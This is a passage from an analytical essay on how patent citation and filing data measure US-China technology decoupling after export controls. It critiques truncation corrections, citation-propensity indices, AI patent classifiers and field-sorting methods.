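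The average wait for a final outcome on an American patent application rose from 26.2 months in January 2025 to 27.9 months in February 2026. If a study counts only citing patents granted within a three-year window, a follow-on application with the average wait had to be filed in the first 9.8 months to be counted at the earlier date, and in the first 8.1 months at the later one. If applications arrive at a steady rate, this added delay of less than two months cuts the citation count by about a sixth. By August 2026 the wait had grown further, to 11% above its January 2025 level, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. GAO doubts that the office can reach its backlog target before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

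The average wait can also rise without newer applications waiting any longer. The USPTO calculates it from applications finished in the latest three months, according to its *Patents data at a glance*. Over the past year, its examiners have prioritized the oldest applications, so American patents granted in 2026 probably include an unusually large number of old inventions.

Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg proposed another correction, which divides a patent's citation count by the average for similar patents, here those from the same year and field. If an American chip patent from 2022 has 2 citations and the average for its group is 0.5, its score is 4. All patents in the group have had the same time to collect citations, so truncation should cancel out. But when the average is this low, one early citation adds 2 points to the score. The method also assumes that delays are similar within the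 group, which is doubtful if the group includes both Chinese and American patents.

A worse problem for studies of export controls is that the correction can remove the effect the researcher is looking for. If Chinese companies stopped citing American chip patents altogether, and every such patent lost half its citations, the group average would also halve and each patent's score would stay the same. Researchers can avoid this by comparing chip patents with patents in a field that the controls do not cover, or Chinese citations with other foreign citations, provided that delays changed equally in both groups.

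Researchers can also estimate a new patent's eventual citations by scaling up its early count, based on the history of older patents. If older patents received 20% of their eventual citations in the first three years, the researcher multiplies the new patent's three-year count by five. But if slower examination reduces the early share to 15%, a patent that will eventually receive 100 citations has only 15 after three years. The researcher then predicts 75, and the citation total appears to have fallen by a quarter.

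Dass, Nanda and Xiao (2017), in *Truncation bias corrections in patent data*, tested such corrections using an update that extended the same American database from 2006 to 2010. The corrections had performed poorly for the last years of the old version. When Dass and colleagues re-examined several published studies, the findings that depended on those years did not hold up in the new data. A study of recent export controls also relies on the last few years of a database.

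Changes in citing habits cause errors that waiting does not cure. *Patent citations reexamined*, the work by Kuhn, Younge and Marco on long reference lists, warns that the process that generates citations has itself changed, so a correction based on old patterns can be wrong even with complete data. Two recent American changes fall in the same years as the export controls:

- Since 19 January 2025, applicants have paid a fee when the references they submit pass 50, 100 or 200 items, up to $800 in total, as USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee* sets out. Documents that the examiner adds do not count towards the fee.
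- In July 2025 the USPTO made its AI search tools mandatory for every application. Squires reports that foreign documents now enter the record more often.

The fee gives applicants a reason to shorten their reference lists, and it took effect in the same month BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Shorter lists could make home bias appear to shrink, and the AI tools could raise American citations of Chinese patents. Sorting patents by filing year does not isolate either change, because both also affect applications that were already pending, so the reference list for a 2023 invention can reflect 2025 practices.

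### The first patents to appear are unusual

Some applications are published in less than 18 months. A Chinese applicant can ask for early publication, and CNIPA then publishes the application right after the preliminary check, according to EPO's *Can I request that my application be published earlier than 18 months*. China also examines some applications faster under priority rules that took effect in August 2017. These rules cover industries the government promotes, including new information technology, and set a target of a decision within a year.

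In the first year and a half after a control, nearly all the new inventions that a researcher can see come from applicants who asked for early publication. Those applicants may want a patent to show investors or officials, or they may have a product close to sale. Suppose Chinese chip companies file 1,000 inventions a year and 20% ask for early publication. After the control, government support for domestic chips leads 40% to ask. Visible inventions double from 200 to 400, and a researcher could report a surge in Chinese invention even though the companies are filing no more than before.

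This bias disappears from publication data once all the applications from a period are more than 18 months old, but it lasts longer in grant data because slow applications remain undecided for years. A quick approval abroad can also lead to a quick decision in the United States, because an applicant whose claims a foreign office has already allowed can request faster treatment at the USPTO through the Patent Prosecution Highway. Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026) puts the wait for a first response at about 11 months with the program and 22 months without it. The first foreign inventions to receive American patents therefore include many that had already succeeded elsewhere, so their quality is a poor guide to the quality of the rest.

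### Reading a study by its filing dates

In any study of export controls, the date that matters is when companies first filed the inventions. The paper's publication date and the patents' grant dates can both mislead. A 2026 paper might use all American patents granted through the end of 2024, about two years after the October 2022 rules. But the average wait between filing and grant is about 26 months, so even the patents granted in the final weeks of 2024 were filed, on average, around October 2022, and almost all the others were filed earlier.

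The Hangzhou invention has a priority date in March 2023 but entered the US patent office in September 2025. A researcher who sorts by US entry date would therefore place it after the Diffusion Rule, although the engineers had finished it almost two years before that rule existed.

Adding this 18-month delay to the date of each control gives the earliest date when published applications can reflect it. That date was November 2020 for the May 2019 restrictions on Huawei and April 2024 for the October 2022 rules. Most inventions that companies first file after the November 2026 remote-access rule will remain secret until at least May 2028.

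## Do American and Chinese AI patents cite each other less than before?

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that American and Chinese AI patents granted up to 2023 cite each other more than before, relative to how often they cite patents from their own country. This agrees with an earlier result for all technologies up to 2019. But companies had applied for almost all of these AI patents before the October 2022 chip rules, so the finding mostly describes the years before the strictest controls. It also depends on how researchers adjust for the growth of Chinese patenting and on which patents they label as AI.

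### The relative citation propensity

The relative citation propensity corrects citation counts for the growth of Chinese patenting. For Chinese patents that cite American ones, it is

p(China→US) = (citations to US patents / stock of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / stock of Chinese patents)

The citations are those Chinese patents make in a given year, and each stock is the number of patents that country's office has granted by then. Suppose Chinese patents make 2,000 citations to a stock of 4 million US patents and 6,000 citations to a stock of 2 million Chinese ones. That is 500 citations per million US patents and 3,000 per million Chinese patents, so the index is 500/3,000, or about 0.17. The average US patent gets about a sixth as many citations from Chinese patents as the average Chinese patent does. An index of 1 would mean no home bias.

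The mirror index covers citations in the other direction:

p(US→China) = (citations to Chinese patents / stock of Chinese patents) / (citations to US patents / stock of US patents)

Here the index uses citations from US patents. If they make 300 citations to the Chinese stock and 30,000 to the US stock, the index is 150 per million divided by 7,500 per million, or 0.02.

### Decoupling and dependence

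Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, combined the two indices into one measure of how separate the countries' technologies are and another of which country leans more on the other. Their working paper, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022), gives the formulas:

Decoupling = 1 − [p(China→US) + p(US→China)] / 2

Dependence = p(China→US) − p(US→China)

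Decoupling is 1 if neither country's patents ever cite the other's, and 0 if both indices equal 1. Dependence is positive if China relies more on US technology than the United States does on Chinese technology, and negative if the opposite is true. In the example, decoupling is 1 − (0.17 + 0.02)/2, or about 0.91, and dependence is about 0.15.

The level of decoupling limits how large dependence can be. If the two indices add up to only 0.19, dependence cannot exceed 0.19. Han and colleagues therefore calculate a conditional version, which divides dependence by the largest value it could have at that level of decoupling. In the example this is 0.15/0.19, or about 0.79, so the relationship is very one-sided even though dependence is only 0.15.

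The indices can also be calculated from the two measures, because p(China→US) equals 1 − decoupling + dependence/2, and p(US→China) equals 1 − decoupling − dependence/2. The table gives the results for four technology classes, using the averages that Han and colleagues report for 2017 to 2019.

| Technology class | Decoupling | Dependence | p(China→US) | p(US→China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information storage | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
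| Basic electronic circuitry | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Metallurgy of iron | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Hides and leather | 0.47 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Information storage, which includes memory chips, and iron metallurgy are about equally decoupled. But Chinese patents make nearly all the cross-border citations in storage, while American patents make nearly all of them in iron metallurgy.

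### What uncited patents do to the index

Now suppose that China's office grants another 2 million patents and nobody cites any of them. Chinese inventors have learned nothing new from American work, and every citation count is the same as before. But there are now 4 million Chinese patents instead of 2 million, so the 6,000 Chinese citations to them work out to 1,500 per million patents, down from 3,000.

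| Measure | Before | After 2 million uncited Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| p(China→US) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| p(US→China) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Decoupling | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Dependence | 0.15 | 0.32 |

If China adds many patents that are rarely cited, its index can double, making the two countries appear more integrated. This could happen in practice, since Chinese subsidies have rewarded companies for patenting. It could also happen without bad patents, because a fast-growing stock contains many recent patents that have had little time to collect citations.

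Han and colleagues argue that basing their measures on citations rather than patent counts limits the influence of uncited, presumably low-quality patents. This is only partly true, because although uncited patents add nothing to the citation counts, they still enlarge the stock of patents.

However, the same addition halves the American index, because the 300 US citations to Chinese patents are also spread over twice as many patents. Changes in the stocks always push the two indices in opposite directions. If the two are multiplied together, the stocks cancel out:

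p(China→US) × p(US→China) = (Chinese citations to US patents × US citations to Chinese patents) / (Chinese citations to Chinese patents × US citations to US patents)

In the example, this product is 0.0033 both before and after. So if both indices rise, cross-border citations must have grown relative to domestic ones. Uncited patents may still make the rise look too large in one direction and too small in the other.

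### All technologies, 2000 to 2019

Han and colleagues used all invention patents from China's patent office and all utility patents, the American equivalent, from the US office. They found that decoupling fell steadily from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization. They excluded 2003 to 2006 because most Chinese patents from those years had no citations to earlier patents in their data.

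Decoupling fell by 0.0685 in total, or 7.4% of its average level of 0.93. Because decoupling is one minus the average of the two indices, that average rose by 0.0685, about as much as its typical level of about 0.07 over the whole period. Cross-border citing therefore grew a great deal from a very low base. For comparison, decoupling between the United States and the European Union averaged 0.51.

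China's dependence on the United States rose until 2009 and then declined, but integration between the two countries continued to grow after 2009. Fang and colleagues mistakenly describe the earlier paper as finding that integration rose and then fell.

The evidence for closer ties is better for the decade after 2009 than for the one before. Between 2000 and 2009, decoupling fell while dependence rose, which is the pattern a large increase in uncited Chinese patents would produce. After 2009, both measures fell, which is possible only if p(US→China) rose. Uncited Chinese patents would have lowered p(US→China), so the evidence for closer ties in the second decade comes from American patents citing Chinese ones.

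Han and colleagues tested the overall trend in two further ways, and both gave similar patterns. First, they included only those Chinese patents that had been renewed at least three times. Renewal requires a yearly fee, so this should exclude many worthless patents. Second, they limited the Chinese patents to Chinese owners and the US patents to American owners. This matters because a Chinese company's US patents may well cite its own earlier work at home, and Chinese owners' share of new US patents grew from 0.03% in 2000 to 4.7% in 2019.

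The trend may not have much to do with the relationship between the United States and China. After rescaling, decoupling between the United States and the EU followed a nearly parallel path. A change common to many countries, such as examiners' better access to foreign documents, could have raised cross-border citations everywhere.

Han and colleagues saw signs of renewed decoupling from 2018 but considered the period too short to judge. Even if the decoupling was real, the Huawei listing of May 2019 is unlikely to have caused it, because companies had typically applied for the patents granted in 2018 and 2019 at least two years earlier.

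The averages also combine fields that differ widely. In 2000 the United States led in nearly every technology class by this measure, but by 2019 China led in 42.9% of them. China's dependence was highest in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, software and smartphones, though it was declining in all four. Newer fields, including machine learning and neural networks, were more decoupled than older ones, and China's dependence fell faster in them.

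Han and colleagues also examined which change tends to come first. When China depended less on the United States in a technology class, that class tended to be more decoupled a year later, and more decoupling predicted more dependence two years later. They suggest a cycle in which Chinese companies learn from foreign technology, develop their own, fall behind when the next wave of technology arrives and have to import again. This is plausible, but the statistics only establish the order of events. Both measures are also built from the same two indices, so an error in either index affects both.

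The 2022 working paper illustrates how citations and inventive output can move in opposite directions. An increase in decoupling of 0.0685 in a Chinese company's main field was associated with 13.1% more patents a year later, but 2.1% lower productivity after two to three years. The patent estimate is statistically strong, while the productivity estimate is weak, significant only at the 10% level. American companies showed no detectable change in either. The published article adds that fields with sanctioned Chinese organisations became less decoupled.

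### Which patents are about AI?

Neither country's patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers train a program, called a classifier, to recognise AI patents from their text. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Precision is the share of the patents it labels as AI that are about AI. Recall is the share of all AI patents that it finds.

Researchers at the USPTO released the AI Patent Dataset in 2021. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it. They used narrow searches in four classification systems to collect a "seed" set of patents that were very likely to be about AI. They drew an "anti-seed" set at random from patents with no close citation or family links to the seeds. They then trained a separate neural network to tell the two sets apart in each of eight fields, including machine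 learning, vision, speech and AI hardware.

Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model, PatentSBERTa, on the same seed and anti-seed patents. They report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the USPTO's classifier. They dropped one of the eight fields, evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples.

The two pairs of figures come from very different tests. Fang and colleagues tested their model on a fifth of the seed and anti-seed patents, which they had set aside. About 20% of these test patents were about AI, and the rest came from a set that the USPTO had chosen to be far from AI. The USPTO's lower scores come from 368 patents outside both sets, many of them borderline, which its examiners labelled by hand. The examiners themselves reached a recall of 81.6% on such patents, but a precision of only 34.8%. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in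 AI Patents*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, also compares the two classifiers without mentioning that the tests differed.

The 40.5% and 37.5% figures are also for the original 2021 version. For the 2023 update, the USPTO team switched to a newer language model and added training patents that had been hard to classify. Fang and colleagues write that the update came without test results, but Pairolero and colleagues report several.

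| Classifier | Test patents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO, 2021 version | 368 patents from outside the training sets | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Fang and colleagues, all fields | A fifth of the seed and anti-seed patents | 97.0% | 91.3% |
| Fang and colleagues, machine learning | The same, for this field | 100% | 95.8% |
| USPTO, 2023 update, machine learning | A fifth of the training documents, including hard cases | 83.1% | 93.5% |
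| USPTO, 2023 update, any AI | 30 documents on which the two USPTO versions disagreed | 68.2% | 79.0% |

The two classifiers have almost the same recall on their most similar tests, those for machine learning, and the USPTO's test included harder documents. The new classifier may well be better, but measuring by how much would require both to label the same random sample of patents. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues also found substantial weaknesses in the widely used methods, including the USPTO's, and released their own dataset.

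The classifier's precision will also be lower in ordinary use, where AI patents are rarer, than in a test where they make up a fifth of the sample. With 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall in such a test, it wrongly flags about 0.7% of the non-AI patents. If it then labels 1,000 patents of which only 50 concern AI, it finds about 46 of those and wrongly flags about 7 others, so its precision drops to 87%. Borderline cases would reduce precision further.

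The question is hard to answer partly because people disagree about what counts as AI. Of the 2.6 million US documents labelled as AI in at least one of the two versions of the USPTO's dataset, 55% are labelled as AI in only one. When three reviewers each checked 100 documents labelled as AI only in the newer version, one agreed with 59% of the labels and another with 20%.

The USPTO's definition, which Fang and colleagues adopt, is also much broader than what the export controls cover. Its largest field in both countries is planning and control, for which Fang and colleagues give the example of a controller that uses fuzzy logic to adjust a processor's cooling. AI hardware, the field closest to the chip controls, is especially hard to label because so many software patents describe the computer that runs the software. AI hardware was the only field in which the USPTO's update did worse than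 the 2021 version in a manual check.

### How mislabelled patents shrink an effect

Labelling errors matter because they mix AI patents with other patents. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Chinese patents a year are about AI. Before an export control, AI patents cite an average of 5 American patents each, and afterwards they cite 3. Other patents cite an average of 2 throughout. A difference-in-differences comparison with perfect labels would find the true effect, a loss of 2 citations per AI patent.

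With a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%, the researcher would find only a quarter of it:

| | 40.5% precision, 37.5% recall | 97.0% precision, 91.3% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents labelled AI | 185 | 188 |
| True AI patents among them | 75 | 183 |
| True AI patents in the comparison group | 125 of 815 | 17 of 812 |
| Fall in the group labelled AI | 0.81 | 1.94 |
| Fall in the comparison group | 0.31 | 0.04 |
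| Estimated effect | 0.50 | 1.90 |

Most patents in the first group are unrelated to AI and their citations did not change, so the group's average fall is smaller than the fall among its AI patents. The comparison group contains 125 AI patents whose citations did change, so subtracting that group's trend removes part of the effect. A study that uses poor labels may therefore find no effect of export controls on AI citations even if there is one.

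Random errors of this kind make any difference between AI and other patents look smaller, but errors related to citing can create a false difference. Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on American patents, then applied it to English versions of Chinese abstracts and claims. They had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test it on, so they checked that the Chinese patents it labelled as AI used similar words to American AI patents and cited them often.

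Those checks make it likely that the classifier finds real AI patents in China. But it may be best at finding the ones that resemble American work, which are probably also the most likely to cite American work. If it misses Chinese AI patents written in a different vocabulary, it counts them as non-AI, and Chinese AI would then seem to rely on American technology more than it does.

### AI patents granted up to 2023

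Fang and colleagues applied their classifier to about 7.7 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. It labelled 876,668 of the US patents and 651,630 of the Chinese patents as AI. China has granted more AI patents a year than the United States since 2020. In 2023, China granted 183,302 and the United States granted 48,197.

They then calculated the relative citation propensity separately for AI and other patents. They counted AI patents' citations to all patents in the other country, not only to those on AI, and used the stocks of all patents. They report three findings:

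- Since about 2005, both indices have risen, for AI and for other patents.
- Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than Chinese non-AI patents do.
- US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than US non-AI patents do.

The rise in both directions is the most secure of these, because uncited patents cannot produce it. It is evidence against decoupling in AI during these years, as far as citations can measure it. Fang and colleagues graph the indices without giving the values, so the size of the rise is harder to judge. Their formula also counts citations added by examiners like any others, so better search tools at the patent offices could account for some of the rise.

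The differences between AI and other patents are less secure, because AI patents mostly cite other AI patents, and for years these made up a much larger share of the American stock than of the Chinese one. Suppose that 10% of 4 million US patents are about AI, but only 2.5% of 2 million Chinese patents. There are then 400,000 American AI patents and 50,000 Chinese ones. A Chinese AI inventor who pays no attention to nationality will cite 8 American patents for every Chinese one, and the index will be

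p(China→US) = (8 / 4 million) / (1 / 2 million) = 4

An American AI inventor with the same habits would have an index of 1/4. For non-AI inventors who cite only non-AI patents, both indices would be close to 1. Chinese AI patents would seem to depend heavily on the United States, and American AI patents would seem to cite Chinese patents unusually rarely, even though no inventor in the example has a home bias.

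The real shares did differ this much for a time. Fang and colleagues classify 15% of new US patents in 2014 as AI patents, but only 3% of new Chinese ones. By 2023 both shares were around 20%, and over the whole dataset the American share was 11% and the Chinese share 12%. If the stocks explain the gap between AI and other patents, that gap should have mostly closed by 2023. Fang and colleagues do not discuss whether it did. A better test would count only citations between AI patents and use only the stocks of AI patents, much as the matched-control studies compare each patent with others in its own field.

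Patent ownership also matters. Fang and colleagues count any patent granted by China's patent office as Chinese, even if the invention came from Microsoft's American laboratories. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest holders of Chinese patents in natural language processing, and their patents may well cite American work more than Baidu's or Tencent's do. Fang and colleagues don't report a version of the index limited to Chinese owners, although Han and colleagues found that such a limit made little difference for all technologies combined.

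Fang and colleagues found the strongest imbalance in algorithmic and data-intensive fields and a more balanced pattern in hardware. If that is right, Chinese patents rely on American ones most in fields where the ideas are often available in published papers and code. But foreign companies hold many Chinese patents in some of those fields, and labels are least reliable for AI hardware, so the contrast could be partly an artefact.

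The SCCEI brief suggests that export controls may interrupt some of these flows, but the study does not test this. Its data could hardly do so for the October 2022 chip rules, because even the US patents granted in December 2023 were filed, on average, around October 2021. US applications filed in the first year of the rules would, on average, have reached a decision between early 2025 and early 2026. The data are more useful for the Huawei listing of May 2019, since most patents granted from late 2021 onwards were filed after it.

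## Are fewer inventions being patented in both countries?

Counts by the world's five largest patent offices show no general decline up to 2020 in inventions filed in both countries. Applicants also filed in China for 20.3% of the inventions they first filed in the United States in 2016, and for 27.4% of those they first filed in 2020. The share of Chinese inventions also filed in the United States rose from 1.6% to 2.7%. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found steep falls after January 2018 in roughly a tenth of technology fields. However, they chose those fields because filings had fallen there, and their data stop almost two years before the October 2022 chip rules.

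### Why companies patent abroad

A company that wants patent protection in both countries has to apply in both. The economists Eaton and Kortum (1995), in *Trade in Ideas*, treated international patents as evidence of where inventions come from and where people use them. Their *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* relates the decision to file abroad to the cost of a patent and the expected value of protection. In its simplest form, a company files if

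profit abroad with a patent − profit abroad without one > cost of the patent

Suppose the Austin company expects to earn $100,000 in China from its cooling system with a Chinese patent, but only $60,000 without one, because rivals would copy it. Translation, lawyers and fees cost $25,000. The patent adds $40,000, so the company files. If an export control halves its Chinese sales, the patent adds only $20,000, less than the cost of filing, so the company doesn't file. Higher fees, or less confidence that Chinese courts would stop copying, could lead to the same decision.

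Chinese engineers still have access to the idea in all of these cases, because the American patent is public. They may even gain, since without a Chinese patent the Austin company cannot stop the Hangzhou company from building the same cooling system for the Chinese market. A fall in American filings in China could therefore coincide with more Chinese use of American technology.

Eaton and Kortum fitted a model to data on patenting, productivity and research in five leading research economies. It implied that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology, although Americans earned 98% of the revenue from their inventions at home. By that estimate, ideas cross borders much more readily than the profits from them, so a drop in foreign patenting may not mean an equal drop in knowledge flows.

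### Broad and narrow families

Researchers differ on how many countries a patent family must cover to count as international. The five largest patent offices, known as the IP5, cover Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States. According to the IP5 Offices' *IP5 Statistics Report 2024 Edition* (2025), applicants in these regions made about 2.1 million first filings in 2020. About 15% led to an application in at least one of the other four regions, and less than 2% led to applications in all five. A family with only American and Chinese members counts as international if two regions are enough, but not if all five are required.

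The choice of definition can reverse a result. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of American inventions with applications in all five regions fell by about a third, from 14,714 to roughly 10,000, but the share of American inventions that reached each of the other four regions held steady or rose. A researcher who counted only inventions with applications in all five regions could report a retreat from foreign patenting that had nothing to do with China.

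For the United States and China, a better measure is the number of patent families with members in both countries. The table combines the 2020, 2023 and 2024 editions of the *IP5 Statistics Report*, which leaves a gap for 2017. The family counts for 2020 are the published shares multiplied by the number of first filings.

| Year of first filing | First filings in the US | Also filed in China | First filings in China | Also filed in the US |
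|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 260,274 | 52,398 (20.1%) | 965,137 | 19,143 (2.0%) |
| 2016 | 264,685 | 53,717 (20.3%) | 1,200,383 | 19,442 (1.6%) |
| 2018 | 250,372 | 59,408 (23.7%) | 1,393,195 | 29,772 (2.1%) |
| 2019 | 248,498 | 62,361 (25.1%) | 1,242,826 | 32,197 (2.6%) |
| 2020 | 232,914 | about 63,800 (27.4%) | 1,344,166 | about 36,300 (2.7%) |

From 2016 to 2020, the number of American inventions also filed in China rose by about 19%, even though American first filings fell by 12%. The number of Chinese inventions also filed in the United States rose by about 87%.

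The shares need more careful interpretation than the numbers because they can fall simply because total filings grow. Between 2015 and 2016, the Chinese share fell from 2.0% to 1.6% even though the number of families rose slightly, because Chinese first filings grew by 24%. Worldwide, foreign applicants' share of all patent applications also fell, from 32.6% to 27.4% in a decade, largely because domestic filings surged, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*.

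The offices also revise their figures. The *IP5 Statistics Report 2019* gave 54,195 American and 20,647 Chinese patent families for 2015. In the next year's edition, those numbers were 3% and 7% lower, so a change of a few percent between editions may reflect revisions rather than a change in patenting.

The offices also assign a family to the place of first filing, not to the applicant's home country, so a Taiwanese company that files first in the United States and then in China adds to the American total. Counting applications by the applicant's residence avoids this problem. American applicants filed 43,090 applications in China in 2022, up from 42,266 in 2021, and Chinese applicants filed 49,344 in the United States, up from 45,842.

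American applications in China fell in 2023, the first full year after the chip rules, but they also fell in Europe, Japan and South Korea, while Chinese applications in the United States rose. Worldwide, PCT applications entering national or regional patent offices fell by 6% in 2023, according to the IP5 Offices, and WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) records a further drop of 3.7% in 2024. A recent fall in American filings in China is therefore weak evidence of a break with China in particular. Family counts can't yet show whether there was one, because the edition published in December 2025 reached only 2020. On that schedule, families from 2023 will appear in late 2028.

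### Sorting 39,000 technology fields

A stable total can hide large changes in a few technologies. Yang and colleagues asked whether American policy had led to general decoupling or to a "small yard, high fence", a phrase for strict limits on a few sensitive technologies. They collected monthly filings from 2015 to 2020 in 39,076 narrow fields of the International Patent Classification. They treated American applications in China as knowledge flowing into China, and Chinese applications in the United States as knowledge flowing out. They used applications published up to March 2023 to limit truncation.

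For American filings in China, their model is

ln(1 + US filings) = β₁ × Post + β₂ × ln(1 + other foreign filings) + β₃ × Trend + field and season effects + error

Post is 0 before January 2018 and 1 from then on, so β₁ measures the change at that date. Filings from other foreign countries control for changes in the field's general appeal to foreigners.

A single β₁ for all fields would hide any differences between them, while a separate one for each field would mostly reflect noise. Yang and colleagues therefore used a classifier-lasso, a method that Su, Shi and Phillips introduced in 2016. The researcher chooses the number of groups, here three, and the program sorts the fields while estimating one set of coefficients for each group. It looks for the values that minimise

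average squared error + λ × average of (|βᵢ − α₁| × |βᵢ − α₂| × |βᵢ − α₃|)

where βᵢ holds the coefficients of field i, the three α's hold those of the groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is zero as soon as a field's coefficients match those of any one group, so the penalty pulls each field towards a group. Yang and colleagues print a sum instead of a product. This is probably a slip, since a sum would pull every field towards the average of all three groups.

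The program found one group with a large fall, one with little change and one with a large rise:

| Group | β₁, US filings in China | β₁, Chinese filings in the US |
|---|---|---|
| All fields together | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| Falling | −0.662 | −0.454 |
| Little change | −0.099 | 0.001 |
| Rising | 0.498 | 0.428 |

Across all fields, American filings in China fell by about 5% and Chinese filings in the United States hardly changed. The falling group contained 4,633 fields for American filings (11.8% of all fields) and 3,351 for Chinese filings (8.6%). Only 1,372 fields fell in both directions, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that different policies affected each direction.

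These percentages may understate how widespread the decline is, because they are shares of all 39,076 fields, many of which had too few cross-border filings to analyse. The data on American filings in China contain 1.1 million monthly observations, enough to follow about 15,300 fields for all 72 months. If Yang and colleagues followed each field throughout, about 30% of the fields they could analyse were in the falling group. The same calculation for Chinese filings in the United States gives about 43%.

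### Fields chosen because they fell

Yang and colleagues then treated the fields where filings fell as the ones that policy had affected. They estimated the effect with a triple difference, which adds one comparison to the difference-in-differences method. They took the change in American filings in the affected fields, subtracted the change in American filings in other fields, and then subtracted the same difference for applicants from other countries.

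Fields entered the affected group because American filings in them had fallen after January 2018, so testing whether American filings in that group fell after that date partly repeats the selection criterion.

Suppose the trade conflict had no effect on patent filings in any of 900 fields, but by chance filings halved in 300, stayed the same in 300 and rose by half in 300. A program that groups fields by how much their filings changed will put the first 300 together, and a test on that group will find a fall of 50%. Comparing with other countries does not remove this false result, because their filings need not have fallen by chance in the same fields.

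The rising group is a reason to suspect that something like this happened. If the trade conflict explains why filings fell in one group, something else has to explain why they rose almost as steeply in another. Both groups may partly reflect ordinary variation. The average field in the data had only 0.63 American filings in China a month, or about 7.5 a year, so a single company dropping a product can eliminate most of a field's filings.

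In one of two checks, a placebo test, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of fields, each as large as the affected group, and repeated the estimate. The results clustered around zero, far from the actual estimate. This shows that the fall was not common to all fields. But the random sets, unlike the affected group, were not selected for falling filings, so the test can't measure how much of the result comes from that selection.

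After they subtracted a steady trend, American filings in the affected fields moved in parallel with other countries' filings for the 20 months before the break, then dropped by about 40% and stayed down for the next 20. Other countries' filings in the same fields barely changed, which makes it unlikely that foreign companies in general had lost interest in those technologies. The comparison is weaker evidence of a response to American policy, because sorting fields by their change in January 2018 tends to produce a step in that month, whatever the cause.

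A more demanding placebo test would repeat the sorting with a false date, such as January 2017, or with German filings in China. If it produced equally large falling groups, the original result would mean little. Researchers could also sort the fields using only odd-numbered months and measure the fall in even-numbered ones, because a chance fall in one set would mostly not appear in the other.

### How large were the falls?

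Yang and colleagues read the coefficients −0.662 and −0.454 as falls of 66% and 45%. When the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of x means a proportional change of eˣ − 1, so the falls are about 48% and 36%.

Even these figures are approximate, because Yang and colleagues added one to each count to keep months without filings in the data. This makes falls look too small in fields with few filings. Halving filings from 20 to 10 changes ln(1 + filings) by −0.65, which converts to a fall of 48%, but halving them from 2 to 1 changes it by −0.41, which converts to a fall of only 33%.

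The triple-difference results also depend heavily on the statistical model and the assumed trend. The table gives each coefficient and the percentage fall it implies.

| Model | US filings in China | Chinese filings in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, no yearly trend | −0.119 (11%) | −0.089 (9%) |
| Logarithms, with yearly trend | −0.438 (35%) | −0.359 (30%) |
| Poisson, no yearly trend | −0.424 (35%) | −0.230 (21%) |
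| Tobit, no yearly trend | −0.240 (21%) | −0.100 (10%) |
| Tobit, with yearly trend | −0.901 (59%) | −0.397 (33%) |

The Poisson model uses the counts themselves, so it doesn't require adding one to each. The Tobit model allows for the many months with no filings.

The first two rows describe the same data. American filings in the affected fields had an upward trend of 0.106 a year, and the larger estimate measures the shortfall against that trend. The years 2018 to 2020 are on average three years later than 2015 to 2017, so adding three years of trend to the larger estimate gives −0.438 + 3 × 0.106 = −0.120, almost exactly the smaller estimate. Filings therefore fell by about 11% relative to the comparison groups, and by 35% relative to the level they would have reached if the trend had continued.

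Yang and colleagues argue that leaving out the trend understates the effect, which is right if growth would otherwise have continued for three more years. But fast growth in a narrow field often slows without government intervention, and the sorting favoured fields where growth stopped in 2018. The Poisson estimate is better evidence of a large fall because it reaches 35% without the trend. It also gives more weight to fields with more filings, so the fall was probably not limited to fields with only a handful. However, the estimate still relies on the same selected fields.

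In the Poisson model, Chinese filings in the affected fields also fell outside the United States, by about 12% at the European Patent Office and about 18% for international applications through WIPO, so there is no sign that Chinese companies simply moved their filings to Europe. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shrinking American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate. International applications are an awkward comparison, however, because many later become U.S. applications.

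### Tariffs and the technologies that fell

The January 2018 break corresponds to American tariffs on imported washing machines and solar panels. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List 16 months later, and the month-by-month comparison ends only four months after that. An American company that decided in January 2018 not to file in China had usually made the invention and applied to patent it at home during the previous year. A sudden fall in that month would therefore reflect a change in where companies wanted protection, not in what they invented.

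Yang and colleagues describe their estimate as the combined effect of many policies, including tariffs, export controls, investment limits and travel restrictions, and of companies' expectations of further measures. Their method does not try to isolate the effect of export controls.

The affected industries do not look like a list of export control targets either. Yang and colleagues matched the fields to 40 industries that the Chinese government considers strategic. American filings in China fell most in biomass and other new energy, and in equipment for making electric vehicles. Aviation equipment, digital culture and next-generation information networks also did worse than average. Chinese filings in the United States fell in several of the same industries, as well as in internet software and electric vehicle manufacturing.

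The fall in information networks fits the American campaign against Huawei and other Chinese telecoms companies. Of the industries that Yang and colleagues name as falling most, networks and software are the closest to computing, and AI and semiconductors are not among them. It is hard to see why controls on sensitive technology would have hit biomass energy hardest.

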